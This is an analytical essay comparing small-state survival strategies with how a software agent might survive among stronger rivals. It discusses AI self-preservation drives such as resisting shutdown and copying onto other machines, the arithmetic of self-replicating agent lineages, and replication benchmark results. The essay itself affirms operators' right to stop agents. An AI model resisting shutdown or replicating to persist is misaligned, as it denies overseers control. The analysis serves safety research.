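# Small-State Security Strategies and Software Agents: Where the Comparison Fails and What Survives

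## What small states do to stay safe, and why software agents are compared with them

Small-state security strategies are the policies weak states use to keep their independence beside neighbours they could not defeat in a war. Scholars of international relations have studied them since the late 1950s. A software agent is a program that pursues goals over many steps by acting through computers. Most today run on a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants. An agent may have to operate among others with far more computing power and money than it will ever have. The survival of small states seems an encouraging precedent for such an agent, but whether it applies depends on what keeps those states safe and how much of that the agent has.

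### What makes a state small

Population is the most common measure of a state's size. Thorhallsson (2018), in *Studying small states*, reports that most work in political science and economics sets the cutoff at 10 or 15 million inhabitants, though some studies set it as low as one million. Such cutoffs are easy to apply, but Wivel, Bailes and Archer (2014), in *Setting the scene*, point out that there is no reason why a country of 20 million should count as a great power and one of 18 million as a small state. They add that threats to a small state usually come from its own neighbourhood, so its world ranking is a poor guide to the danger it faces.

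Two definitions of small states from the late 1960s start from what leaders believe. Robert Rothstein defined a small power as a state that recognises that it cannot obtain security by its own capabilities and must rely on other states, institutions or processes. Other states must recognise this too, according to Vaicekauskaitė (2017) in *Security Strategies of Small States in a Changing World*. Robert Keohane objected that nuclear weapons had put complete security out of reach even for the strongest states, so insecurity could no longer distinguish small states, as Radoman (2018) recounts in *Small States in World Politics*. He instead defined a state as small if its leaders think it can never have a significant effect on the international system, alone or in a small group. A state could in principle meet one definition and not the other, because Rothstein's concerns security and Keohane's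 concerns influence.

Later writers defined smallness by a state's relationships rather than by the state itself. Wivel, Bailes and Archer define a small state as the weaker party in an unequal relationship, unable to change that relationship on its own. If Denmark left NATO, most of the consequences would fall on Denmark, whereas a US departure would fundamentally change the alliance for every other member. The same state can be small in one relationship and large in another. Romania, for example, is weaker than Russia but stronger than Moldova. In *It's Not the Size, It's the Relationship*, Long (2017) proposes dropping the category of small states and studying asymmetry instead.

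By Rothstein's test, a small state is one that knows it cannot secure itself by its own power. This test is the easiest to apply to software because it doesn't depend on territory or population. The relational definition is a useful reminder that an agent, like a state, may be weak relative to one party and strong relative to another.

### The standard strategies

The literature offers small states six main ways to stay safe, and none of them consists in becoming the strongest party:

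- Balancing: joining others against the most threatening power, as Denmark and Norway did against the Soviet Union in the Cold War.
- Bandwagoning: joining the threatening power itself, often because no other ally is available.
- Hedging: keeping useful ties with rival powers while committing to none, as many Southeast Asian states do between the United States and China.
- Shelter: taking political, economic and societal support from a larger state or an organisation, at some cost in autonomy.
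- Neutrality: staying out of other states' wars and alliances, a policy that Switzerland traces to the sixteenth century.
- Self-defence: building forces of one's own to resist an attack or make it expensive.

States combine these strategies. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the three Baltic states kept NATO as their main protection and also, as Vaicekauskaitė describes, raised their own defence spending and sought closer military ties with the United States.

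### Anarchy and the security dilemma

All six strategies respond to what international relations scholars call anarchy, the absence of any authority above the parties that can enforce agreements between them. States under anarchy still trade, sign treaties and usually keep them, but they have no authority to turn to when a stronger state breaks its word. Realists, who put power at the centre of world politics, conclude that each state must ultimately look after itself. Constructivists, who give more weight to shared ideas, reply that anarchy alone determines very little about how states behave. Two states that accept each other's sovereignty can treat each other quite differently from two that do not, even though both pairs live under anarchy.

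Small states have particular reason to want rules. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2018) attributes their preference for multilateral organisations partly to the constraints these put on large states. Small states also have a smaller margin of time and error, as Wivel and colleagues note, whereas a great power can misjudge a neighbour and recover.

Anarchy creates the security dilemma, in which the steps one party takes to be safe make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If a state buys missiles because it fears its neighbour, the neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence, so it buys missiles too. Both states have spent money and neither is safer, even if neither ever wanted war. A software agent that expanded to protect itself could start the same process and bring on the danger it was trying to prevent. If it placed spare copies of itself on other machines as a precaution,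 the owners of those machines would see an intrusion, and a rival might see preparations for an attack.

### The argument from small states

No single author appears to have worked out the comparison between small states and software agents. The argument below combines research on small states with work on how artificial agents with goals would behave.

The closest related work is Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), which applies a bargaining model of war to conflict between humanity and AI with broadly human capabilities. Goldstein expects two causes of war to be especially likely in such a conflict: information failures, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and commitment problems, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise later. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) looks at bargaining among AIs and suggests that advanced AIs might be able to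 make credible commitments that humans cannot. Both works are about AI rather than small states, and their claims about commitment are compatible because they concern different pairs of parties.

Imagine an agent whose only goal is to keep a public archive online. It runs on ten rented servers, earns 120 dollars a day and spends 100. Each of its two rivals has a thousand times its computing power and could find another use for the agent's servers.

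1. An agent with a bounded goal still needs to survive in order to meet it.
2. If safety required outgrowing every rival, even a modest goal would call for vast resources.
3. Small states seem to show that safety does not require this.
4. So an agent with a bounded goal may be able to meet it without trying to dominate anyone, by doing something like what small states do.

A bounded goal is one that limited resources can fully meet, such as keeping one archive online, as opposed to collecting as many documents as possible. The first step rests on an argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which opens with the example of a robot built to play chess. Unless its designers take special care, he argues, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself there, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. It would resist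 being turned off even without a wish to live, because it can't play chess while switched off. Bostrom's *The superintelligent will* (2012) generalized this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same few things help with almost any goal. Both are arguments about what a competent goal-seeker would have reason to do, not measurements of any existing system.

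The second step introduces rivals, and the archive agent's accounts show how much they matter. If all of its costs are rent, a server costs 10 dollars a day, and its daily surplus of 20 dollars would pay for two more. Matching just one rival would take the equivalent of ten thousand servers and cost 100,000 dollars a day, more than 800 times the agent's income. A year's surplus, 7,300 dollars, would pay for less than two hours of parity. If safety means parity or better, the agent must either give up its goal or grow far larger than the goal seems to require.

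That is a serious worry for anyone who hopes that agents with modest goals will behave modestly. The encyclopaedia article *Instrumental convergence* restricts the thesis to agents whose ultimate goals "are themselves unbounded", which seems to exclude the archive agent. Rivalry could make the thesis apply to it anyway. The archive needs only ten servers, but to defend itself the agent would need as many as its strongest rival has, and if the rival reasoned the same way, there would be no upper limit on the number required.

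This is why the third step is appealing. Estonia has no prospect of matching Russia, yet it remains independent. Even a few such cases refute the claim that safety always requires superiority, but they do not show that weakness is usually safe, or that whatever protects Estonia would protect a program. Thorhallsson judges that international conditions have favoured small states more since 1945, and especially since the end of the Cold War, than ever before, so the safety of these states may depend a good deal on the period.

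The argument also has a gap that no fact about states can close. A goal is bounded only if it specifies how much safety is enough, for instance that the archive be online 99 days in every 100. Suppose that each server has a one in ten chance of failing in a given month, that the failures are independent, and that any one working server can keep the archive online. The chance that ten servers all fail in the same month is then one in ten billion, and an eleventh would cut it to one in a hundred billion. Hardly any owner would pay for that improvement, but an agent whose only goal is to make the archive as safe as possible would still have reason to add the eleventh server, and then a twelfth. Governments usually face a limit whether they want one or not, because money spent on defence can't be spent on schools and pensions. An agent with a single goal has no such competing demands, so its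 designers would have to supply the limit.

### What the argument takes for granted

The comparison assumes that the agent values its own survival. States mostly do, since their governments and citizens want the country to continue for its own sake. The archive agent values survival only as a means of keeping the archive online, so it can lose its reason to survive. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself and leave the goal to the other. Similarly, if one of the two rivals could be trusted to keep the archive online, the archive agent would have no reason to survive the handover.

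How far goals in general favour survival is also open to dispute. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis on agents whose basic desires are picked at random. It finds, among other tendencies, a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards preserving the agent's present desires. The second bias supports part of Bostrom's prediction. But with software, a goal can be preserved without keeping a particular agent running, and vice versa.

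The argument also depends on the agent being a distinct party, with interests distinguishable from those of its neighbours. A state has a border and a government, and other states know whom to address. An agent may be one of many running instances of the same model, working for a company that also runs its supposed rivals. In that case "rival" may be the wrong word, and a theory about how separate parties coexist under anarchy barely applies.

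Finally, the comparison assumes that the rivals are not the agent's rightful superiors. This is the assumption most likely to cause harm if overlooked. Russia has no right to close Estonia down, but the people responsible for an agent normally do have the right to stop, correct or replace it, and using that right is not aggression. Small-state strategy does not apply to that relationship, and an agent that treated its operators as a hostile great power would be behaving much as Omohundro's chess robot does. In the archive example, the people who set the agent up may therefore end it whenever they like. The two rivals have no such right, and the comparison applies only to the agent's dealings with them.

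Even where all of these assumptions hold, an agent's situation differs from a small state's in five ways. An agent can exist as many copies, running or stored, so it may survive losing one. It has no territory or population, and whoever owns or controls the machines it runs on can switch them off. Its rivals may be able to read or even change its code, to a degree that no government has managed with a neighbour. An attack on it may be over before any protector could notice. And no established order recognises software agents as members with the rights that a small state can claim from other states.

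## Choosing which states to compare: what the record of state survival shows

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, and Estonia regained its independence in 1991. It is therefore an example of a weak state living safely beside Russia only if one looks at recent decades. Weak states' odds of survival have differed greatly between periods and have also varied with how other states regarded them, so one has to choose which states to compare before assessing their strategies.

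### How often states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of how states lose their independence. Fazal defines state death in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Annexation meets this definition, and so can an occupation that leaves borders unchanged.

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) uses event history analysis to find out which states die. This statistical method follows each state from the year it enters the data until it dies or the data end, and estimates how a given feature raises or lowers its risk of dying. The estimate draws on both the states that died and those that survived, which matters for a question about survival.

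Between 1816 and 1945, about 43 states disappeared, an average of one every three years. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so the same risk per state would today mean losing about one state a year. At that level of risk, a state had more than a one in five chance of disappearing within fifty years. About a quarter of all states in the period ended violently. Others disappeared without being conquered, as Bavaria did when it joined the German Empire in 1871. Nearly half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to Fazal's *State Death* (2007).

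After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the occupations that followed the US invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, although the United States did not want either country's territory.

The danger was greatest for buffers, the states that lie between two rivals. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, and it was not an independent state again for more than a century. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first. Fazal found buffers significantly more likely to die, even after controlling for power and alliances. The archive agent from the earlier example would be in the same position if its two rivals were also each other's rivals.

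Power, on the other hand, was only weakly linked to survival. This supports the argument from small states, because it suggests that weakness alone did not doom a state. But strength may still have helped. Weak states may stay out of quarrels that strong ones enter, and states that arm because they are already in danger may die more often than states that never needed to. Either pattern would hide a benefit of strength in the statistics.

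### What changed after 1945

Fazal attributes the change mainly to a shared norm against taking another state's territory by force. The UN Charter includes the norm, and the United States, which came out of the Second World War much stronger than its allies, saw enforcing it as a key to global stability. Some states comply because they have no territorial ambitions, others because they find conquest unthinkable or fear punishment. Fazal also names causes independent of the norm. Nuclear weapons and the memory of the war gave the great powers reason to avoid another one, and growing trade let countries obtain foreign resources without seizing them.

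The trade explanation might also apply to software agents. A rival that wants ten more servers can rent them for 100 dollars a day at the prices in the archive example, so taking the agent's servers would save the rival very little. This protection would last only as long as servers were easy to rent.

The norm can also protect a state that has done little to defend itself. Fazal's example is Zaire, whose dictator Mobutu Sese Seko could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to hold the country's borders. Zaire was weak, and its own policy explains little of why it survived.

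### Polities without recognition

Even before 1945, some weak states were much safer than others. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were less likely to survive than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted the same powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian leaders took these as recognition of statehood. But Britain never opened diplomatic missions there, and Fazal notes that this omission often came before an invasion. A software agent that pays rent and serves customers has similar commercial ties but no equivalent of an embassy.

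Many political entities have controlled territory without diplomatic recognition as members of the international system. Lemke and Crabtree (2020) call these "territorial contenders" in *Territorial contenders in world politics*. Somaliland is one, and the Islamic State was another. Data sets on international relations have usually left them out, so a conclusion about what helps states survive may apply only to recognised states.

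Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, puts them back in. He counts as a state any set of state-like political entities that control a populated territory, recognised or not. This greatly increases the number of state deaths to study. He finds that strength is unrelated to state death and that winning conflicts is not associated with longer survival. The first result agrees with Fazal's tenuous link and extends it to a wider population. Defeat still raises the risk of death, according to a short review by the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch. The two findings are compatible, since losing a war can end a state even if winning one does not help it survive longer.

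More surprisingly, Lemke finds in the book's fourth chapter, *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), that state death became less likely after 1945 only for territorial contenders. Earlier research had found a decline among sovereign states, but Lemke studies only the developing world, and he attributes the disagreement to that choice. Gleditsch describes the result more cautiously, writing that the sovereignty norm appears to lower death rates more for contenders than for sovereign states.

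The disagreement with Fazal may also come partly from the definition of state death. Gleditsch points out that Lemke includes cases in which a contender replaces a government, and a norm against conquest by other states does not obviously apply to a rebel army that takes the capital. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the norm protected every recognised state equally.

Contenders became safer although they did not belong to the society of states whose rules supposedly made the world safer. An agent without recognition might likewise benefit from general restraint among stronger parties without being a member of anything.

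But the same result casts doubt on the value of membership. If recognised states in the developing world gained little from the norm, an agent that won some form of recognition might gain little too. Risk can also remain high after a large fall. In an invented example, the yearly chance of death falls from 10 to 5 per cent for contenders and from 1 to 0.8 per cent for recognised states. The contenders gain far more but are still about six times as likely to die each year.

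The reason for the improvement is unclear. Lemke calls the finding anomalous because norms of this kind concern dealings between sovereign states. If contenders became safer for reasons connected with holding land or governing people, the improvement would not extend to software. The encouraging reading therefore shows only that recognition may not be necessary for safety, and gives an agent little reason to expect safety without it.

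### Small seizures and the limits of the norm

Dan Altman counts attempts to take any piece of territory, not just whole states. Large conquests have become rare, but small seizures have continued, so by his measure conquest has declined much less. His book *Taking Territory* draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That is about 1.6 a year.

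*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) shows that states have also changed how they take territory. Before 1945, a state that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Now it more often seizes a small area and then tries to avoid a war, a strategy known as the fait accompli. States increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison, betting that the owner will not fight to get them back. Miscalculations of this kind have set off many of the wars since 1945.

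Altman concludes that the risk of war, rather than a norm against changing borders, restrains states. If the norm restrained them, small seizures of territory should have declined along with large ones, but seizures of small areas that carry little risk of war have not. He argues that the decline of war changed conquest, whereas the norm account holds that the change in conquest reduced war. He finds that most of the evidence for the norm's effect does not hold up against the new data.

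Fazal and Altman agree that attempts to conquer whole states became rare. They differ mainly over the cause, which matters a great deal to an agent. If a norm keeps weak states safe, an agent needs the norm to cover it. If the fear of war keeps them safe, an agent needs some way to make an attack harmful to the attacker, or a protector that can do so. Altman's evidence makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, and under it a weak party is still exposed to losses too small for anyone to fight over. If a rival took one of the archive agent's ten servers, the archive would stay online and a protector would have little reason to respond, so the rival could then take another.

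Having little worth taking does not protect a state much either. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) finds that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain attempts to seize it since 1945. It argues that states more often seize territory to be seen doing so, and that many attempts have their roots in military officers' career incentives. A company's engineers have different incentives from army officers, so the career explanation may not apply to software agents. But the finding about land value still weakens the idea that stronger parties ignore those with little worth taking.

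### Is conquest returning?

Since 2025 scholars have also disagreed about the norm's present condition. In a March 2025 essay that RealClearWorld carried as *Conquest Is Back*, Fazal called the norm a pillar of the postwar order and said it was crumbling. She treats Russia's attempt to capture the whole of Ukraine as an outlier, but worries that more powers may be tempted to try the same if Russia keeps parts of the country, especially if other states recognise the transfer. Hathaway and Shapiro, in *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), also see a threat from the United States. They argue that President Trump's threats to use force for territorial claims challenge a prohibition that goes back to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928.

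Their worry fits Fazal's explanation of why conquest declined. If the norm against conquest depends on American enforcement, a change in American policy can undo it. Fazal warned in 2007 that violent state death could become common again if US power or preferences shifted.

A general return to conquest is nevertheless far from certain. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz 2025) describes several ways recent events could destabilise borders, including the growing power of states that want to change them. But most borders between neighbouring states have been free of territorial disputes for at least twenty years, and new disputes over such borders are very rare. The danger is concentrated where a dispute already exists. Further small seizures would not be a return to conquest if Altman is right that they never stopped.

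The rule might also survive but protect fewer parties, as nineteenth-century practice suggests. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, shows that European states took no territory from one another's formally established colonies between 1815 and 1914. By one count he cites, they fought eighteen wars among themselves inside Europe in the same period. They also conquered non-European peoples with great violence, and justified this by calling themselves civilised and their victims barbarous. Britain and France narrowly avoided fighting over Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, in 1898, but the people under colonial rule gained no sovereignty from this restraint. Goettlich expects states to change how they apply today's principle of territorial integrity rather than abandon it.

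The same could happen with software agents. AI companies could fully respect one another's servers and contracts without any of them thinking it owed an agent anything. This would protect an agent only as long as its machines belonged to someone the other companies respected.

### The states that survived the empires

Some weak states kept their independence in the age of empires, without a strong postwar norm to help them. *Resilient Statehood*, an open-access volume edited by Cochrane and Wilson and published by Springer in June 2026, examines eight countries: Afghanistan, Bhutan, Ethiopia, Iran, Japan, Mongolia, Nepal and Thailand. In *6+1 Questions* (2026), an interview on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Cochrane and Wilson reject geography as the explanation and credit diplomacy, strategic concessions, social cohesion, tactical resistance and modernisation at home.

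Thailand's leaders stayed neutral between Britain and France, both of which wanted its territory, and built ties with Russia to influence French ambitions. Thailand was a buffer state, so its survival shows that buffer states can survive despite their higher risk. Ethiopia relied more on resistance, and Orthodox priests led the march against the Italians.

These histories show that survival under such pressure was possible. It is harder to tell whether the strategies caused it, because the editors chose countries that had survived. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the way cases are chosen is connected with the outcome a study tries to explain. Suppose that 100 weak states face an empire, that 80 of them make strategic concessions, and that concessions have no effect. If ten states survive, about eight of them will have made concessions. Someone who reads a book about those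 ten might conclude that concessions work. But about 72 of the 90 states that did not survive would also have made concessions, which is the same proportion. A book about survivors would leave out the Indian states, which had treaties with Britain and did not survive.

The editors say that they did not set out to test hypotheses, that they struggled with the criteria for including cases, and that the book discusses its own limitations. Practical problems also shaped the selection. One contributor could not finish a chapter, the editors found no author for another planned case, and Nepal and Mongolia appear only in short accounts. A detailed history can still provide evidence about causes, for example if French records showed that officials held back for fear of Russia's reaction, but the volume cannot give a success rate. Its final chapter, *Historical Lessons of Resilient States for Governance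 Today* (2026), offers the cases as guidance for present-day leaders, and using them that way requires knowing how often the same policies failed elsewhere.

Some of the survivors also survived only in a loose sense. The introductory chapter, *Resilient Nations* (2026), refers to "complete or high degrees of" independence. The qualification is necessary because Italy took over Ethiopia in the 1930s, and the US occupation of Afghanistan counts as a violent death under Fazal's definition. Japan became an empire itself and annexed Korea early in the twentieth century, so it is a poor model of how a weak party can be safe without expanding.

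### The nearest comparison

The states most like a software agent are unrecognised polities and the African and Asian states that had commercial treaties with the empires but no diplomatic standing. Like an agent, they dealt with stronger parties that did not regard them as full members of any shared order. Where the stronger parties are also rivals, the record of buffer states is relevant too. The match is imperfect, mostly to the agent's disadvantage, because these polities hold territory and govern people, who can resist an occupier and sometimes restore the state. About half of the states that died violently since 1816 came back, and Fazal names nationalist resistance as an important predictor of their return.

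Recognised small states since 1945 are the most obvious group to study and the most misleading. In E-IR's *Interview*, Fazal raises a similar problem with research on civil wars, most of which uses data that start after the Second World War or the Cold War and so cover rather unusual eras. Small states since 1945 have used balancing, hedging, shelter and neutrality, and almost all have survived. This does not establish that the strategies produced their survival, because nearly all of these states, whichever strategy they chose, existed in a period when conquering a whole state had become rare, as did Zaire under Mobutu. Nor can their survival show what the strategies would achieve for a party outside that order.

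Fazal and Lemke both find little connection between a state's strength and its survival. The third step of the argument from small states, that safety does not require outgrowing every rival, therefore holds up reasonably well even when the data include the years before 1945. But the fourth step, that an agent could protect itself by doing what small states do, does not follow from the third.

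## Deciding what survival means for an agent that can be copied

There is only one Estonia, and when the Soviet Union annexed it, the state was gone. The archive agent, by contrast, runs a copy on each of ten rented servers. If eight servers go offline, two copies are still running. If all ten go offline but the operators have a backup, no copy is running, but the agent could be back within the hour. If a rival takes over the archive and keeps it online, every copy of the agent may be gone while the archive operates as before.

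At least three things might therefore survive: a running copy, a stored copy and the goal. Only a running copy can act, for instance by paying rent or responding to an attack. A stored copy costs almost nothing to keep, but it depends on whoever holds it to start it. The goal can outlast every copy, but it can also disappear while the copies keep running, for example if an intruder changes the instructions on all ten servers.

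Which of these an agent has reason to protect depends on how its designers worded the goal, and whether a given strategy succeeds can depend on that wording too. An agent meant to keep the archive online could meet its goal by handing the job to a rival it trusted. An agent meant to keep itself running could not, and if "itself" means one particular copy, backups would not help either. A state that lost nine tenths of its people would have suffered a catastrophe even if its government survived, whereas an agent that loses nine of ten identical copies has lost capacity it can rent again.

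### When a lineage persists

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assesses the risks of agents that pay for their own operation and keep running without human involvement. If an agent funds itself but runs in only one place, shutting down that instance can disable it, however much money it has. At the next stage, the agent treats every machine as disposable and starts new copies elsewhere. Persistence then belongs to the lineage, meaning all the copies descended from one agent. Qu and colleagues argue that this persistence becomes practical when the lineage makes copies faster than others remove them.

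This condition is right about averages but can mislead about any particular lineage. Suppose that each copy produces new copies at an average rate of 1.2 per day, that others remove each copy at an average rate of 1.0 per day, and that what happens to one copy does not affect the rest. The expected number of copies then grows by about 22 per cent a day, but a lineage that starts with a single copy has an 83 per cent chance of dying out.

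To see why, let q be the chance that the line descended from one copy eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability b/(a + b), which ends the line, or copying, with probability a/(a + b). After copying there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = b/(a + b) + q²·a/(a + b).

This equation has two solutions, 1 and b/a, and when a is larger than b the correct one is b/a. A lineage of n copies dies out only if all n lines do, which has probability (b/a)ⁿ. At these rates, ten copies have a 16 per cent chance of dying out, and it takes 26 copies to bring the risk below 1 per cent. A small lineage can easily die out even when it meets the condition by a wide margin, because a few early losses happen close together.

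The formula also assumes that the lineage always has room to grow. The archive agent has very little, because its income pays for at most twelve servers. Under any fixed ceiling, extinction is certain, because a run of bad luck will eventually remove every copy before replacements appear, but the time this takes varies enormously. At the rates above, a lineage of ten copies with a ceiling of twelve would last about 23 days on average. If the same rates were monthly instead of daily, it would last about 23 months. So an agent with a fixed budget needs removals to be rare, not just slightly less frequent than copying.

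The assumption that copies fail independently is the most doubtful of all. Copies of one agent usually run the same software, so a single flaw can bring all of them down, as can a supplier's decision to withdraw the underlying model. If such a shared cause has a 5 per cent chance of removing every copy in any given year, the chance that any copy survives 20 years is at most 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, however many copies there are. The earlier calculation that ten servers would all fail together only once in ten billion months also assumed independence. A shared cause that struck once in a thousand months would make joint failure about ten million times as likely.

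### What replication experiments have found

The evidence on how far agents can copy themselves has changed quickly. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on 20 families of tasks that autonomous replication would involve. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. The study concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They had particular trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

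An agent that can usually complete each step of replication may still rarely complete all of them. If replication took ten steps and the agent had an 80 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all ten only about 11 per cent of the time.

A year later, the security research group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in a closed environment. Success rates for leading models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports rates of 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, 33 per cent for GPT-5.4, and between 6 and 33 per cent for two smaller Qwen models. In one run, an agent based on a Qwen model took an average of about 50 minutes per successful move to a new machine.

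These rates come from favourable conditions. The target machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which machines to target. They also instructed the agents to replicate, so the results measure ability and not whether an agent would try this unprompted. Opus and GPT have no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they installed the weights of a Qwen model. The new machine therefore ran a different model with the same instructions, which makes the 81 per cent better evidence that a goal can spread than that a particular model can.

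Palisade also built a simulator that applies the measured rates to an unlimited supply of targets. In it, Opus produces 13,000 replicas within twelve hours, or one doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit. The Decoder lists replication times and success rates among the simulator's inputs but no rate of removal, and whether a lineage persists depends on how fast copies are removed as well as how fast they are made.

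Three months before Palisade's result, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that models could not reliably complete key steps of replication, although in one laboratory study a model copied what the researchers had presented to it as its own weights. It concluded that the gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence "remains large". Palisade has since narrowed one part of that gap, getting onto a poorly defended machine, but did not test whether a copy could stay there while somebody tried to remove it.

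An October 2026 review is more cautious still, partly because its evidence is older. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", which is a rating of its quality and direction, not an estimate of probability. They chose this rating because the two studies they assess conflict: one by Pan and colleagues supports the capability, while RepliBench counts against it. They searched for studies only up to August 2025, so they didn't consider Palisade's experiment. Their main complaint still applies to that experiment, because a test against weak machines named in advance doesn't show the replication they wanted to see, sustained without human help through a realistic series of obstacles.

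Some current agents seem able to copy themselves quickly where defences are poor. This gives a rough value for *a* in the replication condition under those circumstances, but *b* remains unknown.

### Why fast growth can provoke an attack

Small states have the advantage of staying small. Estonia can't multiply its population in a year, so a stronger neighbour that leaves it alone today will face much the same Estonia later. An agent's size depends on how much computing power it can get, which can change within days. The archive agent earns enough for only two more servers, but a rival can't be sure it won't find a rich backer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AIs able to copy themselves could become far more numerous than humans. They add that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the resulting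 shifts in power, as a cause of war.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains how such a shift can lead to war even between rational parties that know everything about each other. He describes preventive war as a commitment problem. The rising party would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise. Even if the declining party expects no later attack, it may prefer to fight while it is still ahead because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival has grown.

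A two-period model can show when this happens. Each period has a prize worth 1, such as the profit from a market that both parties want. The strong party is one of the archive agent's rivals, not one of its operators. The weak party would win a fight now with probability p1 and a fight later with probability p2, and the winner keeps everything from then on. War reduces the strong party's payoff by cS and the weak party's by cW. Both parties value the later period at d times the present one, where d is at most 1.

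If the strong party attacks now, it gains both prizes with probability 1 − p1, so it can expect

(1 − p1)(1 + d) − cS.

If it waits, it can at best have the whole of the first prize. In the later period the weak party could get p2 − cW by fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves the strong party at most 1 − p2 + cW. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(1 − p2 + cW).

The strong party attacks if attacking is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to

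d·p2 − (1 + d)·p1 > cS + d·cW.

Suppose d is 1 and both costs are 0.1, so the right-hand side is 0.2. For an agent whose chance of winning will rise from 0.05 to 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.5 and the strong party attacks, because it can expect 1.8 from attacking and at most 1.5 from waiting. For a state whose chance will rise from 0.05 to 0.06, the left-hand side is −0.04 and the strong party does not attack. A war would cost that state more than it could expect to win, so the strong party can have both prizes without fighting. The agent and the state are equally weak today, and the strong party attacks the agent only because the agent will become much stronger.

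The contrast depends on how one counts the costs of war. Fearon's model has no last period, and in it the declining party attacks if d·p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)², where c is its one-off cost of fighting. With d at 0.9 and c at 0.1, the right-hand side is only 0.001, and the declining party would attack even the state whose chance of winning rises only from 0.05 to 0.06, because a one-off cost is small next to an endless series of prizes. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) also uses a version in which war destroys a fraction of everything at stake, so the loss from fighting stays large however long the future is. If war destroys a tenth and the parties are very patient, the strong party attacks when the weak party's chance of winning is about to rise by more than about 0.11. It would therefore attack the agent, whose chance rises by 0.55, but not the state, whose chance rises by 0.01. This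 version seems closer to real wars, which tend to destroy part of what the parties are fighting over.

Powell also shows that the same mechanism causes several kinds of conflict. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each party could secure by force. If a party grows slowly, the parties have time to adjust the terms a little in each period, but they would have no time to do so if it could multiply within a week.

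There is some historical support for the idea. German leaders in 1914 feared the further growth of Russian power, and Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk war. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Preventive motives might also help explain why Fazal and Lemke found so little connection between strength and survival, since neighbours may see no need to hurry to attack a state that is weak and likely to stay weak.

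A bounded goal could remove the motive for attack. In the model, the weak party, once strong, takes as large a share as its strength allows. If the agent wanted only a share g of the later prize, the strong party could keep the rest and would gain from attacking only if d·g − (1 + d)·p1 exceeded cS. With the same numbers, g would have to exceed 0.2. An agent that wants ten servers out of a market of thousands wants a much smaller share than that.

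But this helps only if the rival knows that the goal is bounded and that the agent won't build up reserves to protect it. A rival who can't tell will worry as much about a modest agent as about an ambitious one. This is a problem for the argument from small states, because modesty alone doesn't make an agent safe, even though it makes the agent less dangerous.

### Could limits on computing power restore harmlessness?

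A rising party can also make itself less threatening by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon points out that it may gain from this if it avoids an attack. He sees an example in the classical European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was supposed to let others make matching gains. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not always escape the commitment problem in this way, and mentions demilitarised zones as a case where states do limit their own ability to strike first.

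Computing power is the natural thing to limit for an agent. In the two-period example, the limit could be loose enough to let the agent grow a good deal. With d at 1, costs of 0.1 and the agent's present chance of winning at 0.05, the strong party has no reason to attack as long as the agent's later chance stays at or below 0.3.

The difficulty is convincing rivals that the limit holds. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A limit on one copy means nothing if there are others, so it would have to cover the whole lineage, including stored copies that someone could start. Attestation, technical proof that a particular program is running on a particular machine, could confirm what is on the machines that rivals know about, but it can't show that there are no others. An agent could also become stronger without more computing power, because better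 software can get more out of the same hardware.

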